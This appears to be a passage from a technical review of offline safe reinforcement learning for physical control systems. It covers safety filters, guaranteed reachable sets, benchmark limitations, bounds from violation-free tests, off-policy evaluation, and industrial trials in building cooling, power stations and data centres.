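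Tayal and colleagues tested SafeFQL from 500 starting states per task. On a boat task similar to V-OCBF's, it had no violations and earned more reward than every other method tested. With no failures in 500 independent runs, the true failure rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. On five walking and swimming robots with speed limits, SafeFQL broke the limits least and earned the most reward among methods with similarly few violations. The paper shows these results only as bar charts and does not compare SafeFQL with V-OCBF. Calibration moved the threshold on only two tasks, to −0.07 for Hopper and −0.04 for a two-legged walker.

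SafeFQL has a clearer advantage in how fast it computes actions. It took 0.14 seconds for one episode, while FISOR took 0.33 seconds with 16 candidate actions per step and 0.24 seconds with one. SafeFQL took slightly longer to train, at 128 seconds compared with FISOR's 113.

### Guaranteed reachable sets from noisy data

A different approach gives hard guarantees from logged data but requires stronger assumptions. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) computes a set that contains every state the real system could reach. It keeps every model that could have produced the log instead of fitting just one. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) introduced the method.

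Suppose the car's speed changes by $ba+w$ each second, where $b$ is the unknown strength of the brakes and $w$ is a disturbance of at most 0.05 metres per second. If full braking ($a=-1$) reduced the speed by 0.9 in one logged second, $b$ must lie between 0.85 and 0.95. If the drivers never braked harder than $a=-0.2$, and the speed fell by 0.18 when they did so, $b$ could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.15. Ignoring disturbances during the stop, a car travelling at 3 metres per second needs 5.3 metres to stop with the weakest brakes in the first range and 6.9 metres with the weakest in the second. Data from gentle braking therefore leads to a more cautious estimate of the stopping distance, whereas a neural network trained on the same data might confidently predict the wrong distance.

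For a linear system with several variables, put the logged states, actions and next states into the matrices $X_-$, $U_-$ and $X_+$. The set of possible models is

$$\mathcal{M}=(X_+-\mathcal{M}_w)\begin{bmatrix}X_-\\U_-\end{bmatrix}^{\dagger},$$

where $\mathcal{M}_w$ contains all disturbances within the known bound and $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which here solves for the unknown model. The method stores $\mathcal{M}$ as a matrix zonotope, a central matrix plus several others, each multiplied by any factor between −1 and 1. It then applies all these models at once to the set of current states and possible actions, adds the disturbance, and repeats this for each later step. Since the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, the true next state is always in the resulting set.

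A safety function with a fail-safe controller can check this whole set instead of a single simulated run. This would give a conformant model without knowing the dynamics in advance, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The disturbance has a known bound, which the log alone cannot prove.
- The logged states and actions vary enough to determine all parts of the model. Engineers can check this directly.
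- The system is linear, or a polynomial whose possible terms are known, or it has a known Lipschitz constant.
- If the sensors are noisy, engineers also need a bound on how those errors pass through the unknown dynamics. Alanwar and colleagues offer a practical method that does without this bound, but it loses the formal guarantee unless the log contains the most extreme errors.

The Lipschitz case is closest to the systems for which people use neural barriers, and it is also the hardest to justify. It requires the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its response can change, and the largest distance from any reachable state and action to the nearest logged pair. If the constant is 2 and the distance is 0.1, each prediction needs an extra margin of 0.2, and the margins add up over later steps. Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that both numbers are hard to determine in practice.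 They suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant from the steepest change between logged points, but the true constant can be larger if the system changes abruptly where the drivers never went.

V-OCBF needs neither a disturbance bound nor a Lipschitz constant. It can therefore handle a robot with an 11-dimensional state, but it cannot show that an action is safe.

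## Running the trained policy behind a safety function

After offline training, the policy acts on the real system for the first time, and the safety function checks every action it proposes.

If the safety function is sound, the machine stays safe whichever policy proposes the actions, because the induction argument doesn't depend on the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* states this for any sequence of policies, so it also covers a policy that engineers retrain while the machine is in use. Extrapolation errors in the value function can't break the guarantee. Offline training affects only how well the machine does its task and how often the safety function intervenes.

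If the safety function misses some unsafe proposals, however, safety also depends on how often the policy makes them. Suppose the function misses 1% of them. A policy that makes unsafe proposals in 5% of steps then executes an unsafe action about once in 2,000 steps, and one that makes them in 50% of steps does so about once in 200.

### How the guarantee can fail

The guarantee no longer holds if the system changes and the model stops conforming to it. If the car starts 10 metres away at 3 metres per second and accelerates at 0.65 metres per second squared for one second, it ends up 6.7 metres away at 3.65 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time on a dry road. If rain then reduces the braking power from 1 to 0.8, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop. Detecting the rain then is too late, because the state is already infeasible. The safety function has to allow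 for rain in advance, or receive enough warning to slow the car down before the braking power drops.

Software can compare each new state with the set of states that the model predicted. A single state outside the set proves that the model does not conform, and the machine should then stop or operate more cautiously. Even after thousands of states have fallen inside the set, the model may still fail to conform under conditions that have not yet occurred.

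A learned filter can make a policy less safe when it no longer fits the situation. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested one on moving deformable objects to a target. Without a filter, 57.8% of runs were safe. A filter trained offline and then left unchanged lowered this to 18.2%, while one that kept learning during operation raised it to 80.2%. The paper concludes that the filter has to adapt to the current policy as well as to the dynamics, although a sound safety function would not depend on the policy.

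Wrong observations have the same effect as a wrong model. If the sensor reads 10 metres when the true distance is 9.5, the car accelerates at 0.65 and then needs half a metre more than it has. Projection makes this worse because it moves unsafe proposals exactly to the limit, which leaves no margin for error.

The check may also take too long, so the machine needs a default action. Repeating the last action would be dangerous for the car, which has to brake fully after one second at 0.65. The safer default is to follow a backup plan from the previous step. Before the car accelerates, the safety function verifies that full braking afterwards would still stop it in time, so the car can brake if the next check is late. A fast policy such as SafeFQL's leaves more of each control cycle for the check.

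Some safety functions solve an optimization problem at every step, and that problem may have no solution. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a filter that searches for a series of actions ending in a known safe set. If the search succeeds at the start and all disturbances stay within the assumed bounds, a solution also exists at every later step. A failed search during operation therefore points to a starting state with no solution, a wrong model or a numerical problem. Engineers can rule out the first cause by running the filter before the machine moves. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do this in training by drawing random starting states until the search succeeds. If the search fails for numerical reasons, the machine can follow the last successful plan, but that plan isn't guaranteed to be safe if the model is wrong.

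### A safety function learned from the same log

When engineers learn both the policy and the safety function from one log, the two tend to be wrong in the same states. Suppose the safety function misses 2% of unsafe actions in states that the log covers well and half of them in states that it covers badly. If the policy proposes 50 unsafe actions, about one gets through when all 50 are in well-covered states, and about 25 get through when all are in badly covered states. An offline policy makes most of its mistakes in badly covered states, so engineers should expect something closer to 25. Testing the safety function on held-out parts of the log would mostly measure the 2% miss rate.

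An experiment with a simulated chemical reactor shows how misleading such tests can be. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained policies on logs from conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings. They trained a second network on the same logs to predict the cost of an action. During operation, the software shifted each action the policy proposed in the direction that lowered the predicted cost.

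Durkin and colleagues compared two networks that predict cost from the state and action. An ordinary network explained 99% of the variation in cost. The other, whose predicted cost had to be a convex function of the action, explained only 73%, but its corrections worked better. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network relied mainly on the state and learned little about the effect of the action. Such a network can still predict the costs in a log well if the controllers that produced the log acted similarly in similar states.

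With the convex network, a policy that imitated the controllers reached its target much faster, and the reactor stayed within safe limits in all the runs. However, this comparison used a product change that lowers the temperature from 355 to 350 kelvin, which moves the reactor away from the danger of a runaway reaction at about 365 kelvin. The correction also has no formal guarantee, and it adjusts every action instead of only the unsafe ones.

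A learned component is less of a problem if something else verifies its output. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two filters on a simulated car, both with a learned fallback controller. One filter relied on a learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback controller, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop. The simulation-based filter had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each, while the value-based filter had some. But the simulation presumably matched the test environment exactly. Someone with only logged data would have to run the simulation with a learned model, which could have the same gaps as the policy.

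*From Learning to Safety* (2025) derives formal guarantees that hold even if the learned safety certificate is inaccurate. It builds on input-to-state safety, a theory in which a bounded disturbance pushes the system only a bounded distance out of its safe set. Engineers need a bound on the learning error to use such a guarantee, and they cannot get one from a log for states it does not contain.

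### Why performance can fall

Even a perfect safety function can make a good offline policy perform badly. Suppose drivers without a safety function took 10 seconds on a narrow road and 14 on a wide one, so the offline learner prefers the narrow road. If the safety function then limits the car's speed on the narrow road, that route might take 20 seconds. The learned value of the narrow road, though correct for the original drivers, is wrong for a car with the safety function.

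Corrections also lead to states that the log does not cover. For example, a forced second of full braking leaves the car 7.5 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second. If all the drivers approached the wall fast, perhaps none of them was ever in that state. The policy's next proposal is then an extrapolation and may cause another correction. The car can even get stuck in front of an obstacle if the policy proposes full throttle and the safety function blocks it. Since the state has not changed, a deterministic policy keeps proposing full throttle. Continued learning from experience could eventually get the car out, but the deployed policy is fixed.

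Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw a milder form of this on a real miniature drone. A policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once they switched the filter on. Such a policy may keep steering towards a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, a pattern control engineers call chattering. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate.

For an offline policy, the safety function can be active during data collection, during training (as a mask on the value updates), during both, or during neither. The table assumes that it is always active in deployment and that the log records executed actions.

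| Collection | Training | What the learned values describe | Main risk in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The machine without corrections | Unexpected corrections, followed by unfamiliar states |
| On | Off | Allowed actions correctly, blocked ones by extrapolation | The policy keeps proposing blocked actions that look good |
| Off | On | The machine with corrections | The log lacks allowed actions, or the states that follow corrections |
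| On | On | The machine with corrections | Rarely logged allowed actions, or a later change to the safety function |

A learner that stays close to the logged actions avoids much of the risk in the second row. Naive logging pairs the proposed action with the executed action's outcome, so in that case the learned values also reflect the safety function's corrections, but only for that safety function.

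The optimality theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports using the same safety function in training and deployment. But the theorem assumes a perfect safety function and dynamics that never change. It also assumes that the learner can get arbitrarily close to the best policy, which may not be possible with a fixed log. If the function blocks safe actions, the policy can lose reward even with perfect training.

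Other agents complicate deployment because they can react to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four-legged robots in simulation to run past an opponent to a touchdown line, using the same learned filter in training and deployment. The resulting policies won more often than policies from eight other safe-learning methods. The paper also proves that a robot with perfect filters still has a strategy that no opponent can exploit if that opponent also commits to safe manoeuvres. The theorem does not cover an opponent that is willing to collide, which might gain ground by walking at a robot that always backs away.

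### Separating learning from enforcement

In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a learner starts with logged data and continues learning in operation. An earlier version, *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail. The learner tries to maximize reward and may propose any action. A "guardian" replaces each forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, and the system stores the action it executed. The value updates also use only allowed actions in the next state. Training begins mostly with offline data and gradually moves to an equal mix of offline and newly collected data.

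The theorem states that these restricted value updates converge to a unique solution. The proof is the contraction argument given earlier for masked updates, and it assumes finitely many states and actions and at least one allowed action in every state. The theorem does not show that the allowed actions are safe, because the rule that separates allowed from forbidden actions is an input to the method, despite "data-driven safety enforcement" in the later paper's subtitle. For example, a rule that forbids only full throttle meets the theorem's conditions, but under that rule a car 4.2 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second would still crash.

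Another weakness is that the learner compares the values of all actions, including forbidden ones, when it improves its policy, although the new data never contain a forbidden action. The learner can therefore keep choosing a forbidden action whose value it has overestimated, and the guardian has to keep replacing it.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari video games with 100,000 steps of play in each. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human 1, it averaged 3.02, compared with 2.07 for the method it extends and 2.69 for the best other method. The most useful result for deployment comes from six games in which they removed parts of the system:

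| Game | Full method | Guardian on actions only | No guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 286 | 193 | 172 |
| Breakout | 562 | 416 | 434 |
| Crazy Climber | 124,632 | 108,962 | 102,264 |
| Freeway | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| James Bond | 1,276 | 932 | 862 |
| Q*bert | 17,464 | 13,478 | 13,867 |

In the middle column, the guardian still corrected actions, but the value updates did not account for it. This recovered at most 30% of the benefit, and in two games it did worse than having no guardian. These are the only figures here that separate enforcement from matching the values to the guardian, and they suggest that the matching accounts for most of the gain. The exact sizes are uncertain because the full method's score on the game Seaquest is 7,245 in one of the paper's comparisons and 3,062 in another.

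The evidence on safety is weaker. In Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, more than twice that of the next best method. A sound safety function would have prevented every violation, so either the guardian was off during these runs and the figure describes the policy alone, or it was on and its rule missed some violations. Projection is also an odd choice for video games, because joystick moves and button presses have no natural distance between them.

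### Adjusting the policy in operation

Before the new policy controls anything, engineers can run it in shadow mode, where it proposes actions while the old controller acts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting how often the two disagree. Engineers can also run the safety function on the proposed actions to get a first estimate of the intervention rate, though only in states that the old controller visits.

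Once the policy is in control, retraining the whole network on new data is risky without a safety function. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Marvel*, found that methods with a cost limit have trouble moving from offline to online learning because the offline value estimates and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on cost are both wrong for the new setting. They realign the value estimates before any further training and then adjust $\lambda$ with a feedback controller. A safety function makes $\lambda$ unnecessary, but *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that if a fallback controller takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. The paper proposes moving gradually towards safe actions as the safety margin shrinks.

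Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained network unchanged and adjust only a target reward $R$ and a target cost $G$. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, uses a decision transformer, a sequence model similar to those behind language models. It learns from the log which actions people or controllers took in episodes with a given total reward and total cost. The operator sets the two targets at the start of a run, and after each step the software subtracts the reward and cost received in that step.

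The actual totals often miss the targets. With a cost limit and a target of 20, the model had a cost of about 45 in a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle. Wachi and colleagues therefore treat the actual reward and cost as unknown functions of the target pair $z=(R,G)$, and estimate each with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$, which is small near targets that someone has already tried. The upper bound on the cost in trial $j$ is

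$$u(z)=\mu(z)+\alpha_j\,\sigma(z), \qquad \alpha_j=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{|\mathcal{Z}|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of candidate pairs, $\Delta$ the permitted probability of failure and $\pi$ the number 3.14. With 1,000 candidates and $\Delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ is about 5.5 in the tenth trial. A pair with a predicted cost of 12 then passes a limit of 20 if its uncertainty is 1, since the bound is 17.5, and fails if its uncertainty is 2.

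The search starts from a target pair the operator knows is safe. It approves another pair $z'$ if $u(z)+L\,d(z,z')\le b$ for some approved pair $z$, where $b$ is the cost limit, $d$ is the distance between the pairs and $L$ is a bound on how fast the cost changes. Among the approved pairs that might help enlarge the approved set, it tries the one whose cost is most uncertain. Once these uncertainties are small enough, it looks for the pair with the highest reward in the set.

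Three theorems support the method:

- The gap between actual and target totals is approximately a random smooth function that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ logged episodes, plus a small bias. This justifies the Gaussian processes. It assumes nearly deterministic dynamics, a log that contains episodes with totals near the target, and a network that can represent the logged behaviour.
- With probability at least $1-\Delta$, every pair that the method tries has an expected cost within the limit.
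- After enough trials, the method finds a pair whose reward is close to the best that it can safely reach. Wachi and colleagues point out that this does not make the policy itself close to optimal.

"Safe" here means that the expected cost stays within the limit, so single episodes may exceed it. The second theorem also requires the safe starting pair. Wachi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because the operator can choose low targets, but their plots show actual costs above the target in some tasks.

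In nine simulated robot tasks, the method was the only one of seven to stay within the cost limit every time, whether the limit was 20 or 40. The same decision transformer with ordinary targets exceeded the limit of 20 in two tasks. For the four-legged robot, tuning the targets cut the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit and the reward from 0.47 to 0.41. The original targets were too cautious in a one-legged hopping task, and tuning them raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 while keeping the cost at 0.42 times the limit.

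The experiments set $L=0$. With that value, the formula as written would approve every pair as soon as one passed, so the software presumably checked each pair's own upper bound. If so, the guarantee depends entirely on the Gaussian process being accurate. The method averaged 20 episodes for each pair it tried. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

A sound safety function would remove this danger. Engineers could then use the two targets to seek the highest reward at an acceptable intervention rate, counting interventions as the cost. They would have to fit the Gaussian processes to runs with the safety function on, because its corrections change both the total reward and the total cost.

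### Allowing more actions as data accumulate

Data from operation can also show that a safety function is too cautious. Suppose engineers assumed that the car's brakes might produce a deceleration of only 0.8 metres per second squared. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 3 metres per second, the safety function allows accelerations up to 0.31 metres per second squared. If many new records of full braking support a lower bound of 0.95 for the deceleration, this limit rises to 0.57.

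The car can collect these records without risk, because full braking is always allowed and works the same way far from the wall. A shield based on counts doesn't have this advantage, since it needs examples of the blocked action itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* mentions earlier work that follows the first approach, treating the unknown part of the dynamics as a disturbance, learning it with a Gaussian process and relaxing the constraint accordingly. Krasowski and colleagues classify methods that use experience to extend a cautious safe set as probabilistic, because these methods may occasionally miss an unsafe action.

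A deployed policy often produces poor data for this purpose. *Back on Track* (2026) found that retraining robot policies offline on their own runs brought limited gains, because the policies were almost deterministic and the data showed little about alternative actions. Engineers may therefore want to vary the actions within the allowed set. New records also cover only the conditions in which the machine ran, so data from dry summer roads doesn't justify relaxing the limit for winter.

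Engineers should test the new bound on records that they did not use to estimate it. If the new safe set contains the old one, they can switch at any time, because every state that the old safety function permitted still has a verified-safe action. Switching to a stricter function is harder because the machine may be in a state that has no safe action under that function. The car at 6.7 metres and 3.65 metres per second would be in such a state if the engineers returned to the assumption of 0.8, so they should make that change while it is parked.

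## Tests so far and the tests a recommendation needs

Researchers test most offline safe methods in simulation, where a crash does no harm and a policy can run hundreds of times. Engineers have also run a few policies on power plants and cooling systems, for between an hour and several months.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the simulated results come from DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL has one dataset for each of its 38 tasks, with more than 75,000 episodes in total. In 21 tasks, robots move among obstacles or have to keep to a speed limit. In eight, they run or drive in circles, and in the other nine, a car drives on simulated roads.

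Liu and colleagues collected the data by training online safe-learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and saving the episodes that the policies produced during training. They kept the policies fairly random so that the episodes would vary. They then filtered out some of the episodes that had similar total reward and cost. By design, the logs contain both cautious and reckless behaviour.

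Each method is scored on its average reward and on its average cost divided by the cost limit. A result of 1 or less on the second score counts as safe. Each task has three cost limits, which Koirala and colleagues list as 10, 20 and 40 for the circling, running and driving tasks, and 20, 40 and 80 for the rest. With three training runs per limit and 20 test episodes per run, each published score is an average over 180 episodes.

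A policy can pass on these averages and still exceed a limit consistently or by a wide margin. A policy with 15 violations in every episode has a cost of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, so the benchmark counts the policy as safe although it fails the strictest limit every time. On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, one method passed with a mean cost of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 2.67. Since costs cannot be negative, at least one episode must have had more than eight times the permitted cost.

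That method, the simplest in the comparison, imitates only logged episodes that stayed within the limit. By the benchmark's criterion, it was safe on 31 of the 38 tasks. A constrained decision transformer, the kind of model that Wachi and colleagues tune, was safe on 21 and generally earned more reward. The methods based on Q-learning were erratic. Constraints-penalized Q-learning, for example, incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost on one task in which a car presses buttons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated cost. Even a small error in estimated cost can put a policy over the limit, whereas a small error in estimated reward rarely matters much.

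These tests also used the simulator to tune each method's settings, so the scores show what each method can achieve with good settings. An engineer who has only a log can't tune this way and may get worse results.

### What DSRL leaves out

DSRL cannot show how well a method learns from data collected with a safety function in place. Its logs contain many violations that such a function would have prevented. Each record has a single action field, so nobody can compare proposed with executed actions or build the different learning tuples. The benchmark also doesn't supply a safety function, so its scores do not include an intervention rate.

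The benchmark includes filters that alter the datasets. One removes the episodes with high reward and low cost, so that only risky behaviour looks rewarding in the remaining data. On the running and circling tasks, this usually produced policies with higher costs. Another filter relabels up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. A researcher could also delete every episode with a violation, but as in the PROCO experiments, infeasible states can remain after the violations are removed. Collecting the data again with a safety function switched on would be better, and this is possible because the simulators and the collection software are public.

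Later papers changed the cost limits, which makes their results hard to compare. Keswani and colleagues used a single limit of 10 or 5, depending on the task, and Chemingui and colleagues also tested a limit of 5. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, allowed 20 on speed-limit tasks and 25 on tasks with obstacles. In their experiments, imitating the safe episodes gave a cost of about 21 on one obstacle task, which is safe under their limit but about twice the limit of 10 that Keswani and colleagues used.

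*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out another mismatch, which is that the training objective discounts later costs while DSRL scores the undiscounted sum. The usual remedy adjusts the limit by assuming that cost is constant over time. For an episode of 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 20 becomes a discounted limit of about 2. But a policy whose only violations are one in each of steps 501 to 600 has a discounted cost of only about 0.4, measured from the start of the episode. It therefore meets the adjusted limit with five times as many violations as the benchmark allows.

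Haroon and Fleming reran several methods on 15 of the tasks. On eight of them, the constrained decision transformer exceeded the limit even when they set its cost target to a fifth of the limit. It became safe when they retrained it on episodes that their own method had selected. That method learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, selects the highest-scoring episodes, and checks the selection against 200 episodes labelled as within or over the limit. If the check succeeds, there is 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over the limit.

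The certificate covers the training data and does not limit the cost of the resulting policy. Even so, policies that imitated the selected episodes met the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, as many as policies that imitated all the truly safe episodes. Selecting whole episodes seems to matter. When Haroon and Fleming instead reweighted individual steps using the exact costs, two walking robots reached costs of 235 and 169 against a limit of 20. A plausible reason is that avoiding a violation takes a series of coordinated actions, and reweighting single steps breaks up the series.

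*DexDICE* (2026) uses a rearranged version of DSRL that separates safe episodes from high-reward ones. It varies the thresholds for both labels to test how much a method's results depend on the labelling, but the episodes still come from DSRL.

### What runs without a violation prove

If a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

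$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each estimate in the tests of the violation-budget shield came from 15 episodes. Even if no episode failed, the true failure rate could still be 18% based on that estimate alone, so the shield's guarantee has to come from its proof.

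For DSRL, the relevant sample size is often 20 episodes, because each training run produces a different policy. Sixty episodes without a failure across three runs provide some evidence about the training method, but an engineer who deploys one of the three policies has only 20 episodes of evidence about that policy. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes still has a 12% chance of completing 20 without a failure. If a method produced such a policy on each of the 38 tasks, four or five of those policies would probably have no failures in their 20 episodes.

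The steps within an episode do not count as separate tests. A car that starts safely on an empty road will probably stay safe for the next thousand steps, but those steps provide little evidence of how safe it would be on a crowded road. As with SafeFQL's calibration, the bound covers only the tested policy under the tested conditions. Engineers also have to choose the number of episodes before testing.

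Testing for rare failures soon requires an impractical number of trials. Showing that a car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trips without a crash. A safety function reduces the number of trials needed only if engineers can show separately that its model is right.

### Estimating a policy's performance from a log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return or cost from data that another policy produced. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it for chemical plants, where historical data are plentiful and trying an untested controller is expensive.

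The standard method, importance sampling, extends the probability weights described earlier to whole episodes by multiplying them over all steps. With $N$ episodes, the estimated cost of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\mu(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)\sum_t c_t^i,$$

where $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the executed actions. The estimate is right on average if the log could contain every action that $\pi$ takes, but the product of the weights makes it very noisy.

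Suppose a trip has ten steps, and at each step the logged drivers took the new policy's action half of the time. About one trip in 1,024 then matches the new policy throughout, and each match gets a weight of 1,024. A log of 10,000 trips contains about ten matches. If the new policy's true crash rate is 1%, there is a 91% chance that none of those matches includes a crash, in which case the estimated rate is zero. If one of them does, the estimate is about 10%, ten times the true rate.

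Learning a value function for the policy's cost avoids the product of weights but brings back extrapolation error. A learned simulator has the same problem in states that the log does not cover.

The problem is worse when the log was collected behind a sound safety function. Every logged cost is then zero, so the formula estimates zero cost for every policy, including one that always chooses full throttle. The weights can still show that the log lacks actions the new policy would take. If the new policy chooses an unlogged action 30% of the time in some state, the average weight there is 0.7 instead of 1.

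Engineers who will keep the safety function on during deployment should evaluate the policy and the function together. If data collection and deployment use the same function, the executed actions come from the same verified-safe sets, so the logged data can cover them. The evaluation then estimates return, and the safety argument relies on the function. Running the policy in shadow mode, where its proposed actions are recorded but not executed, can give a first estimate of how often the function will intervene.

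Some actions will be too rare in any log to estimate their outcomes. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines the consequences in ICU-Sepsis, a simulation of sepsis treatment that other researchers built from hospital records. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records, so the benchmark relies on assumptions for the outcomes of the other 87%. By default, a rare action has the average effect of the common actions in the same state. Under another setting, a rare action leads to the patient's death.

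Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the 78.2% for the clinicians. Under the pessimistic rule, random treatment gives 0.8% and the clinicians 41.6%. Alif and colleagues prove that without further assumptions the records only place a policy's survival rate in an interval,

$$J_{\text{worst}}\le J\le J_{\text{worst}}+p_\pi,$$

where $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the rate under the pessimistic rule and $p_\pi$ is the probability that the policy takes at least one rare action during a patient's stay. For the clinicians $p_\pi$ is 47.6%, so the interval runs from 41.6% to 89.2%. One policy is certainly better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's.

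This method could settle only 6.6% of the comparisons that involved a policy with rare actions. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones raises the share to 46.3%, but half of the additional results would fail if the rare treatments had 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit. Alif and colleagues checked their method on another simulated sepsis task with known dynamics. With the exact transition probabilities for the common actions, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they estimated the probabilities from data, about one in ten certified comparisons was wrong across their simulated tasks.

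The interval can also bound the violation rate. Suppose the results of the common actions are known exactly and never include a violation, and a new policy takes at least one rare action in 13% of episodes. Its violation rate could then be anything from 0 to 13%. A safety function with a sound model can narrow this range, but a log without violations cannot.

### Trials on physical equipment

In three industrial trials, engineers used logged data to control real machines. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues controlled the cooling plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Zhan, Xu and colleagues adjusted the combustion in coal-fired power stations (*DeepThermal*, 2021). Zhan, Zhu and colleagues controlled the cooling of two server rooms in a commercial data centre (*Data Center Cooling System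 Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

| | Commercial buildings | Coal power stations | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The learned controller's own operation | 1–2 years of operators' actions | 15–20 months from conventional controllers |
| Limits during collection | The same as in operation | Operators and existing controls | Conventional controllers |
| Limits during operation | 59 fixed limits on actions, 24 predicted limits, checks by the building system | Operators carried out the recommended actions | Penalties in the reward, 25°C limit in the cold aisles |
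| Duration | Three months at each site, on alternate days | 1–1.5 hours per test | More than 2,000 hours |
| Outcome | 9% and 13% less energy, predicted limits sometimes broken | Up to 0.52% higher combustion efficiency | 14–21% less cooling energy relative to server energy, no violations |

The test in commercial buildings came closest to using a safety function. Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 candidate settings that met all 59 fixed limits. It then discarded those that a group of neural networks predicted would break any of 24 limits on measurements such as temperature and flow. These two steps amount to masking with a hard check and a learned check. The building's own management system could still make a separate correction to the chosen action before passing it to the equipment.

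Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the old controller, which followed fixed rules and often repeated the same actions. Networks trained on these data predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the actions, much like those of the network in the simulated chemical reactor. The engineers found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They eventually discarded the old controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it, and retrained each day on data from the learned controller. The trial therefore supports repeated offline training on fresh data with fixed limits in place, but it provides little evidence that a good policy can be learned from an old controller's log alone.

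Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, which breaks an assumption of the induction argument. In other cases, the new controller's limits ruled out sensible actions that the old controller had taken. The engineers had to work through these conflicts with the building managers and relax some limits.

At the power stations, Zhan and colleagues learned a simulator from the operators' logs, then trained a policy with a limit on expected cost. They tested it by comparing efficiency before and after operators began to follow its recommendations. At one station, efficiency rose by 0.31% to 0.52% at three levels of output. Some of the change could have had another cause, because there was no comparison period in which the operators worked alone. An operator who can decline a bad recommendation also acts as an unrecorded safety function, so these tests do not show what the policy would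 do by itself.

Of the three, the data-centre trial is the strongest test of purely offline training. The policy set the fan speeds and water valves directly, at first for four of the cooling units in each room and later for all of them. In one comparison, the policy ran for 14 days and the conventional controllers for the next 14. The trial showed lower energy use with no visible loss of safety, since both kept the cold aisles below 25°C. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one are still consistent with up to 13 violations per year of continuous operation.

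Zhan and colleagues sent the cooling units the average of the policy's last five outputs to make the control smoother. The executed action therefore differed from the proposed one even without a safety function, and it lagged behind changes in the policy's output. If that output suddenly changed to maximum cooling, the units would receive a fifth of the change at once and the whole change 20 minutes later. A safety function in such a system has to check the averaged command.

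The data-centre operator would not tolerate violations, so Zhan and colleagues compared methods in a smaller physical test room with 22 servers and a limit of 22°C. They ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two learning methods used little energy but let the room get too warm, while Zhan's team's own method stayed within the limit throughout. The team urges researchers to move away from simulated benchmarks, which it considers unrealistic and often misleading. Its logs had at most 180,000 records for a system with over 100 measurements and controls, whereas common simulated benchmarks provide a million records for much simpler tasks.

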